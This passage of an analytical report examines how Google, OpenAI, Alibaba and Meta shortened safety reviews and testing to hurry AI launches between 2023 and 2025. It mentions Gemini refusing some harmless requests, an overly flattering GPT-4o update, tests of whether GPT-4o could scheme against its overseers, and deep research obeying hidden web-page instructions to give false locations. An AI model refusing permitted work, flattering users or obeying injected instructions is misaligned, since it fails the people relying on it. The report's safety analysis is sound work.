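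According to Insurance Journal, one Google employee called Bard "a pathological liar", and others reported that its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash and its advice on scuba diving could kill. In February 2023, an employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people saw the message, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong on simple facts.

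At a staff meeting on 2 March, employees asked about the botched demonstration. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, answered that "Bard has not launched", as Mollman (2023) reported in *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*. Pichai rejected an employee's description of the project as "a knee-jerk reaction without a strategy", saying that Google had worked on AI for a long time. Krawczyk was right, so Google could still have waited. But it had promised the public a chatbot within weeks, and its investors had just reacted badly to signs of weakness.

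### The overruled evaluation

In March two members of Gennai's team submitted their risk evaluation and recommended that Google block the release. Two people familiar with the process told The New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources also said that she overruled the evaluation. The two newsrooms worked separately and both had internal material, although the same employees may have spoken to both. Gennai's replies confirm that the reviewers submitted a document and that she changed it.

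She disputed what the changes meant. In an email quoted by Communications Today, she said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions" and added risks. She said the reviewers were not supposed to say whether Bard should go ahead, because it was an experiment. She told Bloomberg that she had passed the expanded analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who decided a limited experimental launch was appropriate, with disclaimers, stronger safeguards and more training.

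When Dave and Pardes asked Google about Bard two years later, the company replied that no team with a role in approving or blocking a launch had recommended against it. This reply and the reports about the two reviewers can both be true, despite the apparent contradiction, if an experiment did not need the reviewers' approval. Their team would then have had no role in approving or blocking Bard, and Google could leave their advice out of its answer.

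Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders thought the public might forgive the faults of a product labeled an "experiment." The label was also Gennai's reason for removing the recommendation. Google used a similar label for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025.

Google did limit the launch. *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023) announced a waiting list in the United States and Britain on 21 March and a cap on the length of conversations, a precaution Microsoft had added to Bing only after its launch. The post also showed Bard getting the scientific name of a house plant wrong. Pichai warned staff that "Things will go wrong." *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes* (Prakash, 2023) reports that when one early user asked Bard about the government's antitrust case against Google, it sided with the government. That was embarrassing for Google but much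 less serious than the harm the reviewers had in mind.

Some Google employees believed that the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors, according to Insurance Journal. They may have been right, since a chatbot can be duller and less accurate than its rivals and still be less likely to harm anyone. Tulsee Doshi, who worked on responsible AI at Google, later told the US Senate that the company applied its ethics review to generative AI as it did to other products. Both sides agree that a review took place, so her statement does not settle their dispute over whether the reviewers could have stopped the launch.

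An anonymous former employee said in 2024 that when some staff wanted to examine Bard's training data, they were told Google had to get to market "because we are losing to ChatGPT". Google told Fox Business that the claims were old, came from a single former employee and misrepresented how it launches products. The account of one anonymous and evidently angry former employee would be weak evidence alone, but the slides and Gennai's recorded remarks suggest the same motive.

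Google kept up the pace after the launch. The Information reported in 2023 that staff spoke of "Bard speed", that legal reviews of new features could be finished within a day, and that a feature that had once taken a quarter to prepare now took a week. Google later broke up Gennai's team and moved its work to departments under Walker, the lawyer who had told executives to get in line.

### Gemini's pictures of people

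At the start of February 2024, Google let users of its chatbot create images, including images of people. OpenAI had added an image generator to ChatGPT the previous October. Dave and Pardes reported that reviewers had asked for more time before Google's launch but did not get it. The reviewers were worried about racist stereotypes, a common fault in image generators because they learn from pictures that contain them.

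Google's precautions against that fault caused a different one. Users who asked for German soldiers of the Second World War received pictures of Black and Asian people in uniform. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people when a user asked for somebody walking a dog, for example, but had not allowed for requests where a range would clearly be wrong. The model had also become more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests.

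Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February, about three weeks after introducing the feature, and began restoring it in late August. It also assigned more staff to testing. Pichai called the responses "completely unacceptable" in a memo printed in The Star's *Google CEO blasts ‘unacceptable’ Gemini image generation failure* (2024), and promised better launch processes and more red-teaming. In an account of its safety work, Google (2026) described a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, that approves every model release.

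Sergey Brin, a Google founder who had come back to work on Gemini, told an audience in San Francisco that the company had "definitely messed up", "mostly due to not thorough testing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). He did not say that a deadline was the reason, and SiliconANGLE (2024) cited Bloomberg's finding that Google had added images of people only after several internal reviews. The reviewers may still have had too little time.

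More time might not have helped if Google had spent it on the same tests. A test for stereotypes counts how often a program draws only white doctors or only Black criminals, and a program that varies everybody's race would pass it easily. To find the fault, someone had to ask for a scene from history, which ordinary users did almost at once. A staff test like the one for Bard would probably have caught it. Google seems to have lacked the broad, unsystematic testing that it had relied on too heavily a year earlier.

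### Fear for the search business

When Google decided to build Bard, it was well behind OpenAI in released chatbots, near the front in research and dominant in search. It also put itself at a disadvantage by initially running Bard on a lightweight version of LaMDA. This version needed less computing power and could therefore serve more people, but it meant the public did not see Google's best model. Google's tools for detecting hateful or violent text also did worse than the results OpenAI had published for its own, according to Google's analysis in the slides seen by The New York Times.

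ChatGPT put Google behind in chatbots and threatened its search business at the same time, so it is hard to tell which of the two drove the rush to release Bard. Some of the evidence points to fear for search. Google's founders, who had mostly left its daily work in 2019, returned to discuss the threat to search, a business worth $149 billion a year, and the code red covered the company's major products. Apple and Amazon were further behind in chatbots, and neither released one to the public that spring. Baidu, which dominates search in China, presented its own chatbot on 16 March with recorded demonstrations. The comparison with Apple is imperfect because Google had a chatbot almost ready and Apple did not.

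The US Justice Department offered a version of this explanation in its search monopoly case against Google. According to *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* (Alba and Nylen, 2023), the government argued at trial that Google had held back its chatbots to protect search, and that its quick response to Microsoft proved it. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran search, testified that Google had waited because it was "not quite yet responsible" to offer the technology, given its false and toxic answers. The government had a reason to prefer the less flattering motive, because it needed to show that consumers had suffered.

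Raghavan's defence is hard to reconcile with Google's account of Bard. If Google had waited because chatbots gave false answers, that problem remained in March 2023, when its employees were reporting such answers by the thousand, but the competition had changed. Google could reply that ChatGPT had taught the public to expect mistakes, and that a limited trial with warnings is safer than putting a chatbot into search. The government's theory avoids this difficulty, because protecting search explains both the years of caution and the sudden hurry.

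Google hurried to release Bard as a separate product but moved slowly in search, where it had the most to lose. The slides had set a higher standard for search than for other products, and Krawczyk told staff that "Bard is not search". In October 2023, Google was still offering AI-written search answers only to users in the United States, India and Japan who had opted in.

Google's fear of losing its dominance in search therefore explains Bard's launch better than its lag in AI does, although Google would probably not have cut reviews so sharply if it had already had a popular chatbot. The lag better explains the launch of the image generator. Pictures of imaginary people posed little threat to search, but ChatGPT had offered them for months, and OpenAI's GPT-4 still ranked first on Epoch AI's index.

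### Case entries

| | Bard | Gemini's images of people |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | Google | Google |
| Decision date | About 9 December 2022 to build a rival quickly; final approval in March 2023 | Unknown; no later than the start of February 2024 |
| Model position | Trailing in released chatbots, though near the front in research | Trailing |
| Market position | Dominant in search, which it was defending; new to chatbots | Dominant in search, but behind ChatGPT among chatbots |
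| Trigger | ChatGPT's success and the threat to search; Microsoft's event probably set the day of the announcement | Probably the need to match ChatGPT's features; what fixed the day is unknown |
| What the firm shortened | Independent review, from months to weeks; it lowered the required fairness score and overruled a recommendation to block the launch | Time that reviewers had requested; it did not test enough kinds of request |
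| Strength of evidence | Strong: internal slides, screenshots, a recording and Gennai's partial confirmation | Fairly strong for thin testing (Brin's admission); weaker for a deadline as the cause |
| Company's reply | Senior leaders approved a limited experiment, and no team with a say recommended against it | It apologised, blamed faulty tuning and promised more testing |

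## GPT-4o, released the day before Google's conference in May 2024

By 2024 OpenAI had published rules for deciding whether a new model was too dangerous to release, which Google had not done when it hurried out Bard. GPT-4o, which handled text, images and speech in a single network, was the first big test of OpenAI's rules. OpenAI released it on Monday 13 May 2024, the day before Google opened I/O, its annual developer conference. Staff had about a week to test the model for catastrophic risks. OpenAI concedes that the week was too tight, but denies that it cut corners and says only its own readiness determined the date.

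### The rules OpenAI had set itself

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, issued on 18 December 2023, covers risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or kill or severely harm many people. Staff rate each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and autonomy, which includes a model's ability to copy itself and acquire resources. OpenAI may release a model only if it rates medium or lower in every category with safeguards in place.

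Because testers have to look for the worst case, they also examine versions without safeguards, including some that OpenAI has trained for a particular misuse. They repeat the tests before, during and after training. The company's Preparedness team records the ratings on a scorecard for the Safety Advisory Group. The leadership can act without waiting for the group's advice, but the board can reverse the decision. Outside auditors check the work as often as the group thinks necessary.

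The framework sets no minimum time for this process, so a one-week test did not breach it. The order of events is harder to defend, because if the ratings determine whether a model can be released, the company should be willing to delay the launch until it has them. OpenAI had foreseen the difficulty, since the framework provides for regular safety drills that take account of "the pressures of our business or our culture".

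### A party before the tests

Members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressure to speed through the new tests to meet a May launch date chosen by the company's leaders, three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post (*OpenAI Promised to Make its AI Safe*, 12 July 2024). "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. Before testing began, OpenAI invited employees to a party to celebrate the product. Many employees expected the model to pass but were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new procedure as an afterthought.

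A member of the Preparedness team, speaking anonymously for the company, told the Post how OpenAI had planned for the short schedule. In April he told the company's leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that time would be tight. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A few weeks before the launch, the team began dry runs so that it could start testing as soon as the model arrived. It booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have little time to study the results.

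He said that top executives had fully supported the team and that one week was enough to complete the tests. But he conceded that the timing had been "squeezed", that it was "just not the best way to do it", and that the team had said afterwards, "Let's not do it again." Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners", had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and would allow more time in future.

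The fallback plan answers part of the complaint about the party. With a tested version in reserve, OpenAI could schedule the party without committing to release the new version regardless of the test results. But the plan also made the launch date harder to move, since the leaders had agreed to swap models rather than postpone the launch if something went wrong. The plan could work only if OpenAI had reliable test results in time to make the switch.

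### Nine days and a disputed rating

The Wall Street Journal covered the launch again on 27 September, in an article that Slashdot's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (2024) summarised as describing rushed launches and inadequate safety testing. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, confirmed parts of the Journal's timeline with their own sources. One source said the teams had nine days for their safety assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day to finish. The teams pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches at the request of safety teams, but this time she said the date could not change.

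The nine days probably include the Post's single week plus a day or two of preparation or analysis. Accounts differ on whether the staff finished. The Journal reported that the first results were based on incomplete data. Fortune's source said the staff had not completely finished or verified their tests by the launch, though their preliminary view was that the model was safe. OpenAI's representative had said that a week was enough to complete the tests. Both accounts could be right if the team ran every test but did not have time to check every result.

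The same source said that after the launch, a safety researcher found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion, and told colleagues that it might deserve a "high" rating instead of "medium". Under the framework, a high rating would have barred release until OpenAI added safeguards. OpenAI replied that the higher scores came from a flaw in the later tests, and that hundreds of millions of people had since used the model safely.

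OpenAI is probably right about the rating. The framework reserves "high" for a model as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and in the published tests GPT-4o's articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers. But OpenAI's appeal to safe use is weak, because few people would notice if a chatbot nudged their political opinions. Even if the researcher was wrong, OpenAI was still arguing about the rating after the public had the model. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025.

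### What the system card adds

On launch day, OpenAI told the public only that GPT-4o did not score above medium in any category. It published the results behind that statement in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) on 8 August, 87 days later.

The system card shows that some of the testing lasted much longer than a week. More than 100 outside red-teamers worked on successive versions from early March to late June. They concentrated on spoken conversation, which OpenAI demonstrated on 13 May but did not yet release. *OpenAI debuts a speedier model for powering ChatGPT and more free features* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) reported that paying users would get the new voice mode within weeks. By July OpenAI expected it in the autumn because safety tests were continuing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni in just one*. OpenAI improved the feature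 during testing. An early version correctly refused 83 per cent of requests to identify a speaker by voice, and the released version refused 98 per cent. So OpenAI did slow down for the newest and least familiar part of the product, but only after publicising it.

The text model got less outside attention. METR and Apollo Research, two independent organisations that test models for dangerous abilities, examined it only after its release, too late to influence the decision to launch. METR found no significant increase over GPT-4 in the ability to carry out long tasks alone, and Apollo thought it unlikely that the model could scheme against its overseers with catastrophic results.

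GPT-4o was so far below the limit in most catastrophic-risk categories that hurried testing was unlikely to produce the wrong rating. OpenAI gave it ten attempts at each of 172 hacking challenges, and it solved 19 per cent at high-school level, none at university level and 1 per cent at professional level. It never succeeded in 100 trials of tasks related to copying itself and acquiring resources. Persuasion was the only category rated medium, and it barely reached that level.

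The system card does not date each test, though, so it cannot show how much the team knew on 13 May. OpenAI describes repeated evaluations during development and a "final sweep" before launch. Its study of the model's spoken persuasiveness surveyed more than 3,800 people and questioned them again a week later, so it could not have fitted into the same week as everything else.

OpenAI therefore seems to have followed the steps in its framework but left too little time for the last ones. The Post overstated OpenAI's departure from the framework by writing that it called for biologists with doctorates and outside auditors when risks were high enough. The biologists appear only in a sample scorecard that OpenAI marked as illustrative, and the framework lets the advisory group decide how often audits happen.

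### Whether Google set the date

The launch date alone is modest evidence that OpenAI was responding to Google. A quarter has about 65 working days, so a launch on a random one would have a 1 in 65 chance of falling the day before I/O. But a launch on the day of the conference or the day after would have looked just as suspicious, and the chance of hitting any of those three days is about 1 in 22. OpenAI also launches enough products that one would eventually fall next to a rival's event by accident.

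Better evidence comes from insiders, who told Kahn and colleagues that OpenAI knew Google planned to show new AI features at I/O and tease a model similar to GPT-4o. They said OpenAI scheduled its demonstration for the day before to draw attention away from Google and avoid the impression that Google was pulling ahead. OpenAI denied this and said that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. The denial is hard to reconcile with its representative's account that, in April, the team was worrying about the date and still waiting for the final model, so at most OpenAI had forecast that the model would be ready.

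It is less certain how much longer OpenAI would otherwise have taken. Red-teamers had been using early versions since March. In the weeks before the launch, an unidentified chatbot that appeared to rival GPT-4 turned up on a benchmarking website, and Altman hinted on social media that OpenAI was behind it. With a model at that stage, OpenAI would probably have released it by the summer anyway. The conference may only have determined the exact day and ruled out a short delay, which the safety teams had asked for.

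OpenAI could also hurry without a rival's event to beat. In September 2024 it released o1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. One source told Fortune that Altman overruled many of Murati's teams, who thought o1 was not ready, because he wanted to show potential investors that OpenAI was still a leader in AI. Two members of the board's safety committee said that OpenAI had evaluated o1 rigorously. If the source was right, OpenAI broke its promise to allow more time about two months after the Post reported it in July, and a wish to impress investors may also have contributed to the haste over GPT-4o.

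### The claims in court

Some plaintiffs suing OpenAI go further, alleging that it moved the launch forward by months. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT for months, died by suicide. Their original complaint alleged that Altman had moved up the deadline to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible", the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed that October according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025), alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024. It also alleges that Altman changed the date to 13 May when he learned of Google's plans, and personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Time that OpenAI did a week of testing instead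 of months because it wanted to beat Google's Gemini. Another plaintiff repeated the allegation against Altman in the *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026).

These remain allegations, and the Raines cite press reports for the one-week test. Neither the Post nor Fortune reported a later planned date. According to Fortune, Murati refused the extra time, although she may have been passing on Altman's decision. The Raines also say that the rushed launch set off an exodus of safety researchers, beginning with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. But Sutskever had been absent from the company since the previous November, when he helped to dismiss Altman, so his departure is weak evidence that the launch drove researchers out.

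The week of hurried testing also has little to do with Adam Raine's death. The Preparedness team was checking whether the model could help with weapons and hacking, among other large-scale dangers, and another month of that would not have shown how the chatbot treated a suicidal teenager over hundreds of messages. The Raines argue more convincingly that OpenAI tested GPT-4o mostly with single questions, which they infer from the system card for GPT-5, a later model. GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on refusing instructions for self-harm in single-question tests, but 73.5 per cent in conversations of several turns. Bing had shown in February 2023 that a chatbot's behaviour could get worse in long conversations.

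During early testing, OpenAI noticed users talking to GPT-4o as if they had formed a bond with it, saying things like "This is our last day together", and wrote in the system card that such bonds needed more study. A longer testing period would have helped only if someone had used it to study them. In April 2025, an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o also passed review, partly because OpenAI had not explicitly asked its hands-on testers to look for flattery.

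The courts had not resolved these claims by 1 December 2026 (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated lawsuits. Nine states are also suing OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight that filed in October accuse the company of moving from one release to the next with too little safety testing. If the plaintiffs obtain OpenAI's internal messages and a court makes them public, the messages could show when the company chose 13 May and what date it had in mind before.

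### A leader by habit

OpenAI dominated the chatbot market in the spring of 2024. It put ChatGPT's audience at about 100 million people a week at the time of the launch, according to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), an online essay about the company's finances.

OpenAI had almost lost its lead in model quality. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index until about 29 February 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus probably replaced it, since its version name carries that date. On the day of the GPT-4o launch, Metz and Ghaffary still called GPT-4 the "gold standard", but noted that Anthropic, Cohere and Google had released models that they said matched or beat it on some benchmarks. OpenAI was therefore somewhere between leading and tied when it chose the launch date.

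Fortune's sources described OpenAI as worried about losing its reputation as the leader, which mattered to the investors it was courting. A trailing firm would have had no such reputation to protect, but the worry also depended on rivals being close. A Google conference would hardly have threatened OpenAI a year earlier, when GPT-4 was well ahead of other models.

### Case entry

| | GPT-4o |
|---|---|
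| Firm | OpenAI |
| Decision date | Unknown; no later than April 2024 |
| Model position | Between leading and tied; its clear lead had ended about ten weeks before the launch |
| Market position | Dominant in chatbots |
| Trigger | Google's I/O conference on 14 May, according to insiders; pressure to impress investors may have added to it |
| What the firm shortened | Catastrophic-risk tests, to about a week, and the Safety Advisory Group's time to study them; the system card came 87 days after the launch |
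| Strength of evidence | Strong for the short tests (the company's own admission); fairly strong for Google as the reason (insiders in two newsrooms); only an allegation that the launch moved forward by months |
| Company's reply | One week was enough, an earlier tested version was in reserve, and only internal safety and readiness processes set its dates; it would allow more time in future |

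## Releases after DeepSeek-R1, January to April 2025

OpenAI was watching Google when it rushed GPT-4o, but the next company to unsettle it was DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up less than two years old. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at a small fraction of the price, and let anyone download it. By early April OpenAI, Alibaba and Meta had all launched new models. For most of these launches there is little evidence that R1 changed the date, although the press often presented them as answers to R1 and Altman promised to bring some releases forward.

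### How close R1 came to o1

R1 is a step-by-step reasoning model like o1. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explain how DeepSeek trained it. They started from V3, a model the company had released in December 2024, and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and the training compared each answer's reward *r* with the rewards of the whole group:

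advantage = (*r* − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training makes the model more likely to write answers like the right ones. In an early version called R1-Zero, this raised accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. DeepSeek produced R1 by adding worked examples, general instruction-following and some safety training.

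DeepSeek-R1 was close to o1 on mathematics and programming contests and further behind on factual recall. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because its staff could not easily use o1 from mainland China, so small differences between the two models' scores mean little.

| Measure | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics), % correct | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Codeforces (programming contests), rating | 2,029 | 2,061 |
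| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software), % solved | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), % correct | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code), % correct | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions), % correct | 30.1 | 47.0 |
| Price per million tokens of input | $0.55 | $15 |
| Price per million tokens of output | $2.19 | $60 |

Epoch AI described R1 as on par with o1 in benchmark performance. On 24 January, R1 tied for first place with o1 and an experimental Google model on the Arena ranking that corrects for the length and formatting of answers.

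According to VentureBeat's comparison, OpenAI charged about 27 times as much per token (a word or part of a word) as DeepSeek. DeepSeek (2025) also published R1's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, under a licence that lets anyone copy, change or sell them. A customer could therefore run a model close to OpenAI's best released one without paying either company.

Investors also worried about the cost of training. Guo and colleagues put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, excluding the much larger cost of training V3. Neowin's *Meta creates four 'war rooms' to unravel how DeepSeek is outperforming rivals* gave DeepSeek's figure for its model as less than $6 million, compared with more than $100 million for ChatGPT. Some people suspected DeepSeek of understating its costs, but Epoch AI found this implausible. If the figures were right, American companies' enormous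 spending on chips would buy them less of a lead than investors had assumed. The Nasdaq, a technology-heavy American share index, fell 3 per cent on Monday 27 January, according to Lim (2025) in *DeepSeek isn’t China’s only new AI model*.

OpenAI said it was investigating whether DeepSeek had "improperly distilled" its models, meaning trained on their answers, The Hill reported. This suspicion gave OpenAI a reason to see R1 as less than an equal. Guo and colleagues conceded that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said they had not included such answers on purpose. Whether or not DeepSeek had distilled its models, OpenAI's lead had lasted about four months, from the first version of o1 in September 2024 to R1.

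### Altman's promise and o3-mini

On the evening of 27 January, Altman called R1 "an impressive model" on social media, promised that OpenAI would "deliver much better models" and added, "we will pull up some releases." Executives seldom admit so openly that a competitor will change their launch dates. But Altman didn't name the releases, and OpenAI had already set a date for its next one, which came four days later.

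That release was o3-mini, a small, cheap reasoning model. Quartz reported in December 2024 that OpenAI planned to launch it around the end of January, with the full o3 shortly afterwards. On 17 January, three days before R1 came out, Altman wrote that OpenAI had finalised a version and would ship it in about two weeks, according to Windows Central. A Reuters report carried by ThePrint also gave the end of January as the existing plan. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January. R1 therefore did not bring the release forward, though it might have discouraged OpenAI from letting the date slip.

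R1 may have affected who got o3-mini. On 23 January Altman announced that free ChatGPT users would also get the model, though OpenAI had previously kept its reasoning models for paying customers. That was a commercial decision and did not require less testing.

The testing looks more orderly than it was for GPT-4o. In December, OpenAI had invited outside safety researchers to apply for early access. In the model's system card, dated the day of the launch, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the public had been able to attack a near-final version since 4 January in an arena run by Gray Swan, a security company. That was 27 days before release and 16 days before R1. Attackers succeeded in 3.6 per cent of attempts, compared with 4.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 1.9 per cent for o1.

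OpenAI used a near-final version of o3-mini for its outside red-teaming and for two persuasion studies with human subjects, and the final version for everything else. It argued that the earlier results still held because the two versions shared a base model and differed only by small post-training improvements. The final version was the first OpenAI model that the Safety Advisory Group rated medium for autonomy. OpenAI could have rushed the last week of work and described the changes as "small incremental" improvements, but nobody has produced evidence that it did, so o3-mini does not count as a rushed launch.

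### Deep research before its system card

Deep research, which OpenAI launched two days later, on Sunday 2 February, is a better candidate for one of Altman's early releases. The tool searched the web for up to half an hour and wrote a long report on what it found. It ran on an early version of the full o3, which the public had not yet used. It answered 26.6 per cent of questions correctly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. R1 and o1 had scored about 9 per cent, but without web access.

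The timing of the launch fits Altman's promise to pull releases forward. OpenAI had said in December that the full o3 would follow o3-mini "shortly", and it released a product built on o3 six days after Altman made that promise. A Sunday launch is also unusual, though Altman was in Japan, where it may already have been Monday. The blog post *We're in Deep Research* (2025) said there was an obvious impression that OpenAI had hurried the product out because of R1, to change the conversation, but added that this was "completely unstated and not at all confirmed".

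OpenAI was also trying to catch up with Google, which had launched a similar product of the same name, Deep Research, in December (*OpenAI Does Deep Research, Google Goes to War, Alibaba Answers DeepSeek*, 2025). OpenAI must have begun building its own version well before R1 appeared, because it had trained the model on browsing tasks made for the purpose. At least one outside user had it by 31 January. If R1 sped up the launch, it was probably by days or weeks, but no insider has said what launch date OpenAI had planned before R1.

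OpenAI postponed its safety reporting, publishing no system card at launch and saying nothing about red-teaming. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, publicly expressed disappointment and asked whether the company had run only automated tests. He agreed that releasing a product in stages has value, but wrote that it "doesn't mean 'anything goes as long as it's 200/month'".

He was referring to the price of ChatGPT Pro. At first, only Pro subscribers could use the tool, according to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025). When the blog post's writer asked about the missing card, OpenAI replied that it had tested the early o3, rated it medium risk and put it through its governance reviews. It said it would publish a card when cheaper subscriptions included the tool. In other words, OpenAI believed that its promise to report on safety applied to releases to Plus subscribers,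 free users or software developers, but not to Pro subscribers.

OpenAI's position has some merit, because Pro users could make only 100 requests a month, so misuse would have been slower and easier to notice. But anyone willing to pay could subscribe, and $200 is not much of an obstacle to people with bad intentions. In 2023, OpenAI had promised the White House that it would publish reports on major public releases that were more powerful than the state of the art. A product sold to the public seems to fit that description, especially when OpenAI advertised it as its most capable.

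OpenAI kept its narrower promise by publishing the system card on 25 February, the day Plus subscribers got the tool (Willison 2025, *Deep research System Card*). But Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, counted the 23-day gap between launch and card as a failure to publish on time. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) listed the gap among several worrying signs at OpenAI that spring, along with a looser safety framework and a Financial Times report of shorter testing.

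OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) reported that the model was the first the company had rated medium for cybersecurity. The model was also rated medium in the other three categories of OpenAI's framework, and a medium rating still allowed release. The card also described attacks in which a web page contains hidden instructions for the model. In tests that involved images, a version without safeguards obeyed instructions to give a false location in 5 of 27 attempts, and the version with safeguards did so in 1 of 38. These findings made the delay in publishing the card more important, because Pro users had already been using the tool on arbitrary web pages for three weeks.

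OpenAI wrote that it had finished rigorous testing before the Pro launch and had found ways to improve its methods. After that launch, it "took the time before broadening the release" to do more human and automated testing of selected risks. The card does not give dates for individual tests, so outsiders cannot tell how much testing OpenAI did before 2 February. Testing further between stages is normal for a staged release, and the extra tests seem to have covered ordinary harms more than catastrophic ones. The card's lateness is well documented, but the only evidence that R1 caused it is one social media post and the timing.

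R1 had a clearer effect on OpenAI's policy on open-source models, but it did not lead to a rushed release. Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about such models, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). He postponed OpenAI's downloadable models in July 2025 for more safety tests, and the company released them in August.

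### Alibaba at the Lunar New Year

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer and cloud computing company, launched Qwen2.5-Max on 29 January 2025, the first day of the Lunar New Year, when most of China is on holiday. The unusual timing is the main evidence that Alibaba was hurrying. DeepSeek had become the most talked-about company in the country a few days earlier, and Alibaba sells access to AI models through its cloud business.

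Alibaba compared Qwen2.5-Max with DeepSeek's V3, not with R1. Both Qwen2.5-Max and V3 were ordinary chat models, and V3 had been out for a month, so Alibaba could have been preparing its answer to V3 before R1 came out. In that case, R1 may have changed only the day of the announcement. Lim described several Chinese launches in the same week, which some analysts, jokingly or not, called "coordinated psyops". But companies in China often release products just before the long Lunar New Year holiday, so the holiday alone might have caused the cluster.

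There is even less evidence about testing. Alibaba's announcement was mostly about benchmark scores. Guo and colleagues later tested an older and smaller Qwen model and found that 13.8 per cent of its answers to their safety questions were unsafe, against 25.2 per cent for R1 without filters. This is mild evidence that Alibaba's usual safety training was adequate, but the model came from an earlier launch, so the result can't show whether Alibaba skipped anything in January.

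Fortune (2025) accurately reported in late February that companies "from OpenAI to Alibaba" had been releasing models rapidly, and that the pace had quickened since R1. But this does not mean that R1 prompted any particular launch. OpenAI, for example, had announced o3-mini a month before R1.

### Meta's emergency teams and Llama 4

R1 threatened Meta's position as the best-known Western supplier of downloadable AI, which Meta had gained by giving away the weights of its Llama models. R1 was better than any Llama and just as free. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Meta is reportedly scrambling ‘war rooms’ of engineers*, relayed a report by The Information that Meta had set up four teams to study DeepSeek. A Meta director reportedly feared that DeepSeek's model would outperform the next Llama, which Meta then expected to release early in 2025.

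According to Neowin, two of the teams would work out how DeepSeek had made its models so cheap to train and run, one would study its training data, and one would consider redesigning Llama. Meta told The Information that it regularly evaluated all competing models, which was surely true, but companies don't usually set up four emergency teams for routine evaluations.

R1 probably delayed Llama 4 at first, because a redesign takes time. The Information reported in early April that Meta had postponed the launch at least twice, partly because the model had fallen short on reasoning and mathematics. Llama 4 was also the first Llama to use a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. DeepSeek had used it in V3, where about 37 billion of 671 billion parameters are active at a time. According to TelecomLive's *How China's DeepSeek may have made Mark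 Zuckerberg lose faith*, which cited CNBC and the Financial Times, Meta had tried to copy DeepSeek's techniques. The site is a weak source, and Meta could have chosen the design independently, since other companies had used it for years.

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on Saturday 5 April. Large companies rarely launch important products at a weekend. When a user asked why, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, replied that this was when the model was ready. Meta could have waited for the Llama developer conference it had scheduled for 29 April. It may have wanted to release the models before another company's launch, but that is a guess.

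Meta advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1,417 for Maverick, enough for second place. It disclosed in small print that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download. The experimental version gave long, chatty answers full of emoji, which voters liked. Arena's operators said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to please human voters, and they tightened their rules. When they added the downloadable Maverick, it ranked around thirty-second.

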